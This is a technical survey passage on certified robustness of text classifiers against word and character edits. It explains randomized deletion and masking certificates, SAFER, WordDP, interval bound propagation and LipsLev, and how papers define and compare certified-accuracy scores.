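The deletion certificate has a ceiling too. With $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, the radius is the largest $r$ for which $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is at least one half. Set against the median radii that Huang and colleagues report for their malware detector on one set of Windows programs, the ceilings are:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius (bytes) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
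|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 |

At least half of the files get a vote so close to unanimous that their radius is almost the largest the formula allows. The median radius in these experiments therefore mostly reflects the chosen deletion rate, and a better detector could not have raised it. In *CERT-ED*, the median radius for spam and for the LUN news articles is also the largest any classifier could get, 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%. The median for film reviews at the same rate is 2, well below that maximum, so a more confident base classifier would raise it.

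The radius can also grow for one class at the expense of another. A spam filter might return "spam" whenever at least 30% of the samples vote for it, not just when a majority does. *RS-Del* allows for such thresholds. If a class needs a share $\nu$ of the votes to win a two-class contest, its radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} (1 + \nu - p_1) \right\rfloor$$

With a deletion rate of 0.9, a spam message with 95% of the votes for "spam" now has a radius of 9 edits instead of 5. A legitimate message with 95% of the votes for "legitimate" needs 70% to be classified as legitimate, and its radius falls to 2. This may be a good tradeoff, because spammers have a strong incentive to disguise spam and few people have a reason to make a legitimate message look like spam. With such thresholds, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much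 as 582 at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with the same accuracy.

### A deletion rate that depends on length

A deletion rate that works well for texts of one length works badly for others. At a 90% rate, a 400-word article keeps about 40 words, which is often more than a classifier needs to recognise the topic, but its radius cannot exceed 6. The eight-word review keeps less than one word on average, and 43% of its samples are empty.

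Empty samples are a serious problem for short texts. The base classifier gives every empty sample the same label. If that label is "negative", a positive eight-word review can get at most 57% of the votes. A single edit can lower that share by up to 10 percentage points, to below half, so the review's certified radius is zero however good the classifier is. With 40 words, only 1.5% of the samples are empty.

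In their experiments with *AdaptDel*, which deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts, Huang and colleagues give a text of $n$ words the rate

$$\psi(n) = \max\left(p_{\text{lb}},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{lb}}$ is a minimum rate and $k$ is the number of words that a long text keeps on average. They choose $k$ so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate. If the average is 230 words and the minimum is 0.9, then $k$ is 23. A 460-word text then has a deletion rate of 0.95 and a 920-word text 0.975, and both keep about 23 words.

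The minimum applies to every text shorter than the average. Without it, the formula would delete nothing from a text of 23 words or fewer, and a classifier that always reads the whole text has no certificate. But with the minimum, the eight-word review still loses 90% of its words, so this version helps long texts and makes no difference to short ones. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group.

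The earlier proof fails here because the attacker can now change the deletion rate. Inserting one word into a 460-word text raises the rate from 0.95 to about 0.9501. The proof required the samples shared by the original and altered texts to have the same distribution, and they no longer do. After the insertion, a shared sample that keeps 40 words is about 4% less likely, and one that keeps 10 words is about 3% more likely.

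The new proof has to assume the worst possible distribution of the base classifier's votes. In this example, the worst case is a classifier that votes for the winner mainly on samples with many words kept, because those samples become rarer after the attack. Huang and colleagues treat the search for this worst case as a *knapsack problem*, the task of filling a bag to a required weight with the least valuable items. Each possible sample is an item whose weight is its probability under the original text and whose value is its probability under the altered text. The votes for the winner must reach a total weight of at least $p_1 - 1 + \psi^{a}$, as before. Taking the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first gives a lower bound on the winner's probability after the attack. A similar calculation gives an upper bound for the runner-up.

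There is no longer a simple formula for the radius, so a program searches for it by trying increasing edit budgets, starting from zero. For each budget, it checks every split into deletions, insertions and substitutions, and it stops when the runner-up label could tie with the top label under one of them. At six edits there are 28 splits to check. The search is short because the bounds depend only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence, so one check covers all altered texts with the same split. If the deletion rate depended on the words, the program would have to check the altered texts one by one.

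### Estimating the vote from samples

All these certificates start from the class probabilities. For the 40-word text with four words kept, a computer could calculate these exactly by running the base classifier on all 91,390 possible choices of words. A 230-word text with 23 words kept has about $10^{31}$ choices, which is too many to run, so researchers estimate a lower bound on $p$ from random samples, as they do for images.

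Most of these papers follow the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which for masking or deletion goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of random samples, label them with the base classifier, and pick the most frequent class.
2. Draw a new and larger batch, and count the votes for the class already picked.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on the class's probability that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, the error level.
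4. If the bound is above one half, put it in place of $p$ in the certificate. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no answer.

The second step uses a new batch to avoid a bias. Suppose two classes are almost tied, so that either could by luck collect enough votes to look like a clear winner. If the class is fixed before the votes are drawn, only a lucky result for that class produces a false certificate. If the procedure picks the class with the most votes and then uses the same votes to bound its probability, a lucky result for either class produces one, and the chance of an error nearly doubles. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the procedure that uses a single batch for both steps. Reusing the batch makes almost no difference when one class is far ahead, and in a two-class problem halving $\alpha$ would make up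 for it.

For the third step the usual choice is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound. If $m$ of $N$ samples vote for the class, the lower bound is the value of $q$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=m}^{N} \binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i} = \alpha$$

The left side is the chance of getting $m$ or more votes if the true probability is $q$. For any smaller $q$, a result this good would occur with probability less than $\alpha$. When every sample agrees, only one term is left and the bound is $\alpha^{1/N}$. The bound is valid for any number of samples, unlike the normal-approximation margin of error, which would give a lower bound of exactly 1 for a unanimous vote.

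The runner-up form also needs an upper bound for the runner-up class. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues compute both bounds from the same batch and assign half of $\alpha$ to each, so the chance of either being wrong is still at most $\alpha$. They also set the radius to zero if the two batches disagree about the leading class. *CERT-ED* uses the same rule, and its classifier still returns its prediction in that case, but without a guarantee.

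### The cost of few samples

With too few samples, the bound falls well below the true probability and the radius shrinks. For the 40-word masking example with $\alpha = 0.05$, the results are:

| Votes for the winner | Lower bound on its probability | Words certified |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 0.898 | 4 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.937 | 5 |
| 3,800 of 4,000 | 0.944 | 5 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.970 | 5 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.997 | 6 |

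The first three rows all have a 95% vote share, but the certified radius is one word smaller with 100 samples than with 1,000. The same is true of a unanimous vote, which needs 401 samples to reach the maximum radius of six words. More samples don't increase it further.

With Gaussian noise on images, only the number of samples limits the radius, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples to choose the class and 100,000 to bound its probability. In *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 to choose the class and 4,000 for the bound. Using fewer samples for the bound reduces the certified radius for text only slightly, because at deletion rates around 90% a few hundred unanimous votes already give the largest possible radius.

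Certifying the 7,600 test texts of AG-News with 5,000 samples each still takes 38 million runs of the base classifier. With the sample sizes that Cohen and colleagues used, it would take about 760 million.

Seferis and colleagues derive how the average radius and certified accuracy depend on the number of samples. They conclude that for images, too, a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number is enough with little loss. This would matter most for large models that take seconds to produce an answer. Their result is for Gaussian noise on the image given to a model that reads both images and text, and they leave changes to words and characters for later work. The table above suggests that masking behaves similarly, since going from 1,000 samples to 100 shrinks a radius of five or six words by one word.

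The text papers also allow a higher risk of error. *CERT-ED* certifies at 95% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. For a test set of 1,000 texts, that confidence level is consistent with up to 50 wrong certificates. Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, which allows one. The text certificates probably contain far fewer errors than the limit, because rounding the radius down to a whole number of edits usually leaves some margin for error.

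Text papers have no strong reason to keep $\alpha$ at 5%, because a stricter level would reduce the certified radius very little. With 4,000 unanimous votes, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.001 moves the lower bound from 0.9993 to 0.9983, and the masking example still certifies six words. With 3,800 votes out of 4,000, it still certifies five. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their certified accuracy hardly changed with $\alpha$.

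### Abstention and the vote after an attack

Certifying a text takes thousands of samples, but a classifier in daily use only has to return the leading class, which takes fewer. Cohen and colleagues give a separate procedure for this, which draws one batch of samples and tests whether the gap between the top two classes could be due to chance. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 100 samples, the classifier returns the leading class if the vote is 70 to 30 but abstains if it is 60 to 40.

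More samples make abstention rarer. Cohen and colleagues' photograph classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, while certifying one image took 110 seconds.

These rates are for images that no attacker has changed. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change which class has the highest true probability, but can make the top two probabilities nearly equal. In the masking example with a top-class probability of 0.95, changing five words may reduce that probability to 0.523. The certificate is still correct because 0.523 is a majority, but a classifier that draws 1,000 samples and tests the result at $\alpha = 0.05$ would abstain on such a text about 70% of the time. If it returned the class with more votes without testing, it would be wrong about 7% of the time.

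The guarantee is about the ideal smoothed classifier, which counts every possible sample. Levine and Feizi make the same distinction and keep the certificate's error rate separate from the prediction's. A user who needs a reliable answer on attacked texts can draw more samples for each prediction or, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, certify only the budgets at which the winner stays clearly ahead. Requiring this margin would reduce the radius in the masking example from five words to four. With four words changed, the winner still has at least 59% of the true vote, and 1,000 samples are almost always enough to confirm the winner.

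## Certificates for synonym lists and certificates without sampling

Masking and deletion certificates are measured in altered words, so each text has a radius. An attacker with a synonym list can usually replace every word at once, so a certificate against this attacker either holds for a text or does not, and certified accuracy is a single percentage instead of a curve. Masking cannot provide such a certificate, because if every word can change, any sample that shows words may contain a changed one.

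### SAFER and the overlap between word sets

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) built a smoothed classifier that replaces words at random instead of hiding them. Each word has a *synonym set*, the words the attacker may put in its place, and a *perturbation set*, the words the smoothing draws from. To make a sample, the procedure replaces every word with a random member of its perturbation set.

Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "decent". The smoothing now draws from the perturbation set of "decent" instead of that of "good". If each set has 100 words and they share 90, then 90% of the draws are equally likely from either text, and only the other 10% can affect the vote. For each word $i$, let $q_i$ be the smallest such overlap with any of its listed synonyms. Since the draws are independent, the share of samples that can switch when the attacker replaces every word is at most

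$$D = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

As with masking, the answer is safe when $p_1 - D > p_2 + D$. Ye and colleagues proved that nobody can derive a tighter bound from $p_1$ and $p_2$ alone.

Take the three-word review "surprisingly good film", with invented overlaps:

| Word | Synonym with the smallest overlap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| surprisingly | unexpectedly | 0.95 |
| good | decent | 0.90 |
| film | movie | 1.00 |

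The product is 0.855, so $D$ is 0.145 and the winner needs a lead of more than 0.29. A vote of 70% to 30% gives a lead of 0.40, so the review gets a certificate. A vote of 64% to 36% gives a lead of 0.28, which is just too small.

The formula also works for an attacker who may replace only some of the words. With a limit of one word, only the smallest overlap counts, so $D$ is 0.10 and a lead of 0.20 is enough. With a limit of two, the two smallest overlaps count. SAFER could therefore produce a curve of certified accuracy against the word limit, but Ye and colleagues concentrated on the hardest case, in which every word may change.

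The overlap of 1.00 for "film" can occur in practice because of how they build the perturbation sets. They link words through chains of synonyms and give each word the 100 closest words in its linked group. If the group has fewer than 100 words, every member gets the whole group, so swapping one member for another has no effect on the samples. They could not use the whole group for every word, because a chain of synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. In a similar network, Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

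Even with a unanimous vote, a text can get a certificate only if the product of the overlaps is above one half. Long texts therefore need overlaps very close to 1. If each replaceable word has an overlap of 0.98, a text can have at most 34 such words and still get a certificate.

Ye and colleagues estimated the lead from 5,000 samples per text at 99% confidence. For two classes, their error margin raises the required lead by about 0.046. They certified 81.16% of IMDB film reviews with a convolutional network, which processes text through a short sliding window, and 87.35% with BERT, a much larger pretrained language model. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, they certified only 24.92% with the convolutional network.

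### How a shorter list raises the score

If researchers remove "decent" from the attacker's list, the worst remaining synonym for "good" might be "fine", with an overlap of 0.95. The product then rises to 0.9025, and the required lead falls from 0.29 to 0.195. The review with the 64% to 36% vote now gets a certificate, although the model, its random samples and its votes are the same.

Removing a synonym from the list can never lower an overlap, because $q_i$ is a minimum over the list. If the list is empty, $D$ is zero and certified accuracy equals clean accuracy, apart from the allowance for sampling error. A score against synonym substitution therefore has to be reported with its list, just as a score against edits has to be reported with its radius.

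Synonym lists differ between papers even on the same data set. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB for their convolutional network, but Ye and colleagues reported 79.74% for the same method. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight neighbours per word and used a language model to discard replacements that made the sentence implausible. Ye and colleagues allowed every word above a similarity threshold. They also retrained the network and tested it on a different sample of reviews, so the lists may not explain the whole gap. SAFER's 81.16% is comparable with 79.74% but not with 74.2%.

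### WordDP and differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a standard for protecting the records in a database. It requires a computation to be random enough that changing one record multiplies or divides the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to certify image classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) later applied it to text in a method called WordDP, which treats the text as the database and each word as a record.

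Their guarantee is meant to cover any replacement of up to $L$ words with listed synonyms. Let $s_1$ be the average score of the top class over the random computation and $s_2$ that of the runner-up. At worst, the attack divides $s_1$ by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and multiplies $s_2$ by $e^{\varepsilon}$. The top class therefore stays ahead if

$$s_1 > e^{2\varepsilon} s_2$$

With two classes whose scores add up to 1, the top class needs a score above 0.73 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, above 0.88 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and above 0.95 at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. Wang and colleagues found that almost no IMDB review met the condition once $\varepsilon$ reached about 1.5.

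The randomness comes from the *exponential mechanism*, a standard way of choosing at random among discrete options. Here the options are versions of the text with up to $L$ synonyms swapped in, and versions with scores close to the original's are more likely to be chosen. Calculating the exact probabilities would mean running the model on every version, so Wang and colleagues draw versions uniformly and give more weight to those the mechanism is more likely to choose. Certifying an IMDB review took 6.25 seconds with their method and 230.35 seconds with SAFER. The certificate holds only with a stated probability because they estimate the scores from samples.

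On AG-News, WordDP's certified accuracy mostly rose as $L$ increased. A fixed classifier's certified accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, but $L$ sets both the budget and the versions of the input that the smoothing draws, so each value of $L$ gives a different classifier. The results for several values of $L$ therefore do not form one model's certified accuracy curve.

The proof also has a gap when $L$ is smaller than the number of replaceable words, because it assumes that the original and altered texts have the same set of possible versions. Suppose $L$ is 1, "good" can become "fine", and "film" can become "movie". From "good film", the mechanism can never choose "fine movie", which is two swaps away, but it can if the attacker submits "fine film". No factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ can bound a rise from zero to a positive probability, so the mechanism does not meet the definition of differential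 privacy. The two sets match if every word may change and all the words in a group of synonyms share one list.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, the method from the 2019 papers on typos and word swaps, needs no random samples. For each word, Jia and colleagues first draw a box around the vectors of the word and its synonyms. At each position in the vector, the box runs from the smallest value among these words' vectors to the largest.

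Suppose word vectors have only two numbers, with "good" at $(3, 1)$ and its one synonym "fine" at $(2, 2)$. The box allows the first number $x_1$ to be anything from 2 to 3 and the second number $x_2$ to be anything from 1 to 2. Let a very simple classifier use these scores:

$$\text{positive} = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad \text{negative} = x_2 + 1$$

Within the box, the positive score is at least 5 and the negative score is at most 3. The positive score is higher even at these limits, so the text has a certificate. With more layers, the method computes a lower and an upper limit for each number in one layer and uses these limits as the box for the next. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights.

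The check can fail even if no synonym changes the answer. Take another classifier:

$$\text{positive} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \text{negative} = x_1 + 0.5$$

The positive score is higher than the negative score for both words, at 4 to 3.5 for "good" and 4 to 2.5 for "fine". But over the box the positive score can be as low as 3 and the negative score as high as 3.5, so there is no certificate. The low positive score comes from the corner $(2, 1)$, which is not the vector of either word. The calculation also sets $x_1$ to 2 for the positive score and to 3 for the negative score, which cannot happen in a single text.

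Depth makes this worse because each layer's box leaves out how the numbers in the previous layer depend on each other. Suppose one layer computes $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes $(u+v)/2$ and $(u-v)/2$, which equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. The limits are 3 and 5 for $u$, and 0 and 2 for $v$. The limits for $(u+v)/2$ are therefore 1.5 and 3.5, although $x_1$ can only be between 2 and 3. These two layers double the interval's width, and ten such pairs would make it 1,024 times too wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which introduced CISS, reports no usable result for this method on BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

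Researchers can keep the boxes small by training the network to produce good worst-case scores. Jia and colleagues added the worst-case loss, calculated from the intervals, to the ordinary training loss. On 1,000 IMDB reviews they found:

| Training and network | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps added, convolutional | 35.2% | 0.3% |
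| On worst-case loss, convolutional | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| On worst-case loss, LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true robust accuracy of the network trained on random swaps may be much higher than 0.3%, but its intervals are too wide to prove it. For the convolutional network trained on worst-case loss, the true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. An LSTM reads a text word by word, which makes its chain of calculations much longer, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the intervals get looser along this chain. Certifying all 1,000 reviews with the convolutional network took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

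Certification results also depend on the word vectors. Jia and colleagues passed standard vectors through an extra trained layer before drawing the boxes, so that training could arrange synonyms to fit tightly inside them. When they left out that layer, or drew the boxes before it, certified accuracy on their development reviews never exceeded 52.2%. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together, which increased the number of examples they could verify by up to 33.2%.

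Huang, Stanforth and colleagues limit the number of substitutions, so their version of the method does produce a curve. Boxes around individual words would allow every word to change at once, so they start from every version of the text with one substitution and treat each as a shift away from the original. For a budget of three, they triple the length of each shift and take the region spanned by the results. Any combination of three substitutions lies inside this region, because the sum of three shifts is the average of the three tripled shifts. They use boxes as before from the first layer onwards.

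### LipsLev and the size of one edit

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, does not follow a region through the network. It calculates in advance the most that any single character edit can change the gap between two class scores. This number is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the correct class $y$ leads class $j$ by $m_j$ points and one edit can change that lead by at most $G_j$, the certified radius is

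$$R = \min_{j \ne y} \left\lfloor \frac{m_j}{G_j} \right\rfloor$$

If the lead is 4 points and each edit can reduce it by at most a constant 1.5 points, two edits can remove at most 3 points, so the radius is 2. A single run of the classifier gives the lead and therefore the radius.

The constant is a product of one factor per layer. Each character enters the network as a vector. Inserting or deleting a character changes the input by the length of its vector, and substituting one character for another changes it by the distance between their vectors. The first factor is the largest of these changes. In a convolutional layer with a window of ten characters, one character can affect ten windows, so the layer's factor is the sum of the greatest effects a character can have at each position in the window. The last factor depends on how far apart the weights of the two classes are. Abad Rocamora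 and colleagues handle insertions between layers with a version of edit distance that compares lists of vectors instead of characters.

An ordinary network's constant is far too large for this to be useful. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a normally trained network had a constant of about 129, so the correct class would need a lead of about 129 points to be certified against one edit, and none of the sentences was certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps the overall constant at or below 1.

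On AG-News, the resulting classifier has a certified accuracy of 38.80% against one character edit and 13.93% against two, with a clean accuracy of 74.80%. For a single edit they could also try every altered text and adapt interval bound propagation to insertions and deletions. The table compares the methods on the same networks, all trained using Euclidean distance between vectors:

| Data set | True robust accuracy, one edit | Certified by interval bounds | Certified by LipsLev |
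|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% |
| SST-2 | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% |
| IMDB | 46.73% | 37.57% | 8.67% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% |

LipsLev's main advantage is speed, since it certifies fewer texts than interval bounds on two of the four data sets. It took about 0.01 seconds per AG-News text, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive search and 32 seconds for interval bounds. The adapted interval method was slower than exhaustive search because it still had to run the first layers on every altered text, up to 85,686 of them. It also could not handle two edits.

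Adding convolutional layers to LipsLev also lowered both its clean and certified accuracy. Transformers, the networks behind BERT and most current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and nobody had worked out a constant for their tokenizers. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional text classifiers.

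### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Interval bounds and LipsLev give *deterministic* certificates: the calculation gives the same result each time, and the proof has no error probability. These certificates apply to the network itself, so a user can classify a text by running the network once. SAFER and the other smoothing methods give *probabilistic* certificates, which hold at a stated confidence level. These apply to the smoothed classifier, so the user still has to sample to classify a text after certification. However, smoothing works with almost any base classifier, including BERT.

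Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the two approaches by applying the random deletion method from *RS-Del* to their own convolutional classifiers, with a deletion rate of 90%. On AG-News, clean accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and certified accuracy against one edit was 4.60%, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. On SST-2, smoothing had the higher certified accuracy, 22.40% against 14.57%. The comparison probably understates what smoothing can achieve, because they smoothed networks trained for LipsLev and do not mention retraining them on texts with most of the characters missing.

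Smoothing gives much stronger results on AG-News with a larger base classifier. The *CERT-ED* classifier has a median radius of two word edits there, which covers any single character edit. At least half of the test texts are therefore certified against one character edit, although the classifier may label some of them wrongly.

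## Turning certificates into a score: the definitions in use

After certifying a test set, researchers have a list with one row per text. Each row contains the correct label and either the model's answer with a certified radius or an abstention. Papers use different rules to reduce this list to a percentage.

Take ten invented texts. A smoothed classifier gets seven right, with certified radii of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 words. It gets two wrong, with radii of 4 and 2, and abstains on the last. At a budget of two words, five rules give five different scores:

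| Rule | Texts that count | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, radius at least 2 (standard) | 5 | all 10 texts | 50% |
| Radius at least 2, right or wrong | 7 | all 10 texts | 70% |
| Correct, radius at least 2 | 5 | the 7 correct texts | 71% |
| Correct, radius at least 2 | 5 | the 9 texts with an answer | 56% |
| Correct, radius more than 2 | 4 | all 10 texts | 40% |

Only the 50% and 40% figures are lower bounds on the share of all ten texts that the model gets right under any attack within the budget. The 70% figure includes two wrong answers that an attacker cannot change. The 71% figure measures robustness only among correct answers, so a model that is rarely right could still score highly.

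### Whether wrong answers count

Lecuyer and colleagues required a correct answer when they defined certified accuracy for PixelDP, their method for images. *Text-CRS*, *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* do the same for text.

Wang and colleagues define two scores for WordDP. Their *certified ratio* is the share of test texts that meet the certification condition, whether or not the model's answer is right. Their certified accuracy counts only the texts that meet the condition and also get the right answer. For the ten texts, these scores are 70% and 50%. The difference cannot exceed the model's error rate, so the two scores are nearly equal for a model that is almost always right.

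SAFER's certified accuracy follows the standard rule, with a whole synonym list in place of a radius. Ye and colleagues define it as the percentage of data points on which the smoothed classifier is "certified robust". That wording resembles a certified ratio because it doesn't mention correctness, but they have already defined "certified robust" to mean that the classifier gives the true label for the original text and for every allowed version of it. Their test also measures how far the true class scores above the highest-scoring other class. This margin is negative for a misclassified text, so the text cannot pass, apart from sampling error.

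The more recent *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is less clear about the rule. It certifies large language models by hiding random words, filling the gaps with synonyms and taking a vote over the largest group of variants with similar meanings. Its printed formula for certified accuracy counts every text whose radius reaches the budget, which would give the ten texts a score of 70%.

Their certification algorithm suggests a different score. It takes a text and a label $y$ and finds the largest budget at which $y$ stays safely ahead of every other class. It computes the model's prediction in a separate step, so $y$ is presumably the correct label. On a text that the model gets wrong, $y$ is behind from the start, so no budget meets the condition. The two misclassified texts would then fail at a budget of two words, and the score would be 50%.

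The theory in *CluCERT* does not settle the matter, because it derives the radius for the class with the highest lower bound, which is the model's own answer and may be wrong. If the code follows the theory, wrong answers get positive radii and the printed formula counts them. If it follows the algorithm instead, the radius already accounts for correctness, and the formula gives the standard score for any budget of one word or more. However, the algorithm needs the correct label, so it can run on a labelled test set but could not certify a new text in use.

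Readers can often tell which rule a paper used from the value of its curve at a budget of zero. Under the standard rule, the curve starts at the clean accuracy, which is 70% for the ten texts. If wrong answers count, it starts at 90%, because every text except the abstention has a radius of at least zero. A curve that starts well above the clean accuracy must include wrong answers or leave out some of the texts.

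### Which texts to divide by

Lecuyer and colleagues also report *precision on certified examples*, the share of certified predictions that are correct. At a budget of two words, seven of the ten texts have a large enough radius and five of those are correct, so precision is 71%. The score among correct texts is also 71%, but only because the number of certified texts happens to equal the number of correct texts. At a budget of three words, four of the five certified predictions are correct, so precision is 80%, while four of the seven correct texts are certified, so the score among correct texts is 57%.

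Precision can rise as certified accuracy falls. At a budget of five words, only one text still has a certificate, and the model classifies it correctly, so precision is 100% and certified accuracy is 10%. Precision is still useful if an application acts only on certified predictions and passes the rest to a person, which is one of the two uses Lecuyer and colleagues propose. In the other, the application must classify every text, so certified accuracy is the relevant figure.

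Wang and colleagues add a score they call *conditional accuracy*. They take the texts that WordDP certifies against up to $L$ synonym swaps, attack them within that limit, and report the share that the model gets right. A valid certificate guarantees that the attack cannot change the answer, so conditional accuracy should equal precision on certified examples, apart from sampling error. A clear shortfall means either that a proof failed or that the attack went beyond the allowed swaps.

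The WordDP results do show a shortfall. Wang and colleagues report a clean accuracy close to 100% on both data sets, which implies that nearly all certified texts should survive the attack. Their highest conditional accuracy is 97.2% on IMDB but only 71.9% on AG-News. The attack may have made substitutions outside the budget, since it takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and also swaps named entities, whereas the WordDP lists are based on word vectors. Another possible cause is the gap in WordDP's proof when $L$ is smaller than the number of replaceable words.

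The clean accuracy close to 100% is also surprising, because the underlying network has a clean accuracy of only 88.4% on IMDB and 91.8% on AG-News. Averaging over synonyms is unlikely to correct nearly all of its mistakes. More likely, Wang and colleagues tested only texts that the network already classified correctly. If so, their certified accuracies are percentages of those texts, and a score of 60% on IMDB would correspond to about 53% of the whole test set.

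Abstentions raise a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues count an abstention as a failure. Their results for ordinary predictions on photographs show why this matters:

| Random copies per image | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy over all images | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 65% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 69% | 70% |

Leaving out abstentions makes the classifier that uses 100 copies look four points better than the one that uses 10,000, although it gives fewer correct answers. Most of its abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so excluding them removes mainly difficult images.

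*CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* return an answer with a radius of zero instead of abstaining. This can change a score only at a budget of zero. If the tenth text in the example got a correct answer with no guarantee, clean accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%, but certified accuracy at a budget of one word or more would stay the same.

### How the budget enters the score

In their main text, Cohen and colleagues count an image if its radius is at least $r$, but in their appendices the radius must be greater than $r$. For images this makes almost no difference, because a radius can be any positive number and very few images have a radius of exactly $r$. The exception is when $r$ is the largest radius the sampling allows, because every image with a unanimous vote has that radius.

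For text, radii are whole numbers, so a radius often equals the budget exactly. With "more than", the score at a budget of two words is the standard score at three words, so the whole curve shifts left by one word. For the ten texts, the curve starts at 60% instead of the clean accuracy, because the correct text with a radius of 0 no longer counts.

The wording of the guarantee can cause the same problem. Cohen and colleagues' theorem and the reordering certificate in *Text-CRS* cover only changes strictly smaller than the radius, while a radius of 2 in *CERT-ED* includes changes of exactly two edits. This difference matters only when the attacker's changes come in whole units.

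The budget can also be a percentage of the words in a text. Self-Denoise, a method that uses a language model to fill in the hidden words before classifying the text, reports certified accuracy this way. If all ten texts have 40 words, a 5% budget allows two changed words and the score is still 50%. If the text with a radius of 5 instead has 200 words, the attacker may change ten of them. This exceeds the radius, so the text no longer counts and the score falls to 40%, even though no radius has changed.

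Rounding can also change the score. Five percent of a 30-word text is 1.5 words, so a radius of 1 is enough if the researchers round down to one word but not if they round up to two.

*CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* use edit counts but also plot certified accuracy against certified cardinality, the number of texts that a certificate covers. A text counts at a given cardinality if its certificate covers at least that many texts. A longer text may therefore count when a shorter one does not, even if both have a radius of 2.

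SAFER's main results have no such scale. *Text-CRS* has a separate one for each of its four operations, and a certified accuracy for reordering cannot be compared with one for synonym substitution. The table below sorts the scores by the choices described so far:

| Score | Correct answer required? | Divided by | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, Lecuyer and colleagues | Yes | All examples | Size of the change to the pixels |
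| Precision on certified examples, Lecuyer and colleagues | Yes | Certified examples | Size of the change to the pixels |
| Certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues | Yes | All examples, with abstentions as failures | Euclidean distance, "at least" or "greater than" |
| Certified accuracy, SAFER | Yes, as part of the certificate | All examples | Whole synonym list |
| Certified ratio, WordDP | No | All examples | Up to $L$ synonym swaps |
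| Certified accuracy, WordDP | Yes | All examples, but perhaps only correct ones in the test set | Up to $L$ synonym swaps |
| Conditional accuracy, WordDP | Yes, on the attacked text | Certified examples | Up to $L$ synonym swaps |
| Certified accuracy, *Text-CRS* | Yes | All examples | A separate limit for each operation |
| Certified accuracy, *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* | Yes | All examples | Edits, or number of texts covered |
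| Certified accuracy, *CluCERT* | Not in the formula, apparently yes in the algorithm | All examples | Substituted words |

For its main results, RanMASK fixes the share of texts at half and reports how many words an attacker may change, rather than the reverse. This number summarizes the whole curve, and such summaries have their own definitions.

### Mean and median radius

The mean radius of the ten texts depends on how one counts the two errors and the abstention. The radii of the seven correct texts add up to 18. If errors and abstentions count as zero, the mean is 1.8 words. If the wrong answers keep their radii of 4 and 2 and the abstention still counts as zero, the mean is 2.4. The mean over the correct texts alone is 2.57.

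The mean of 1.8 has a simple link to the standard curve. A correct text with a radius of 3 counts once at a budget of one word, once at two and once at three, so adding up the curve adds up the radii:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=y_i]\cdot R(x_i)=\sum_{r\ge 1}\mathrm{CertAcc}(r)$$

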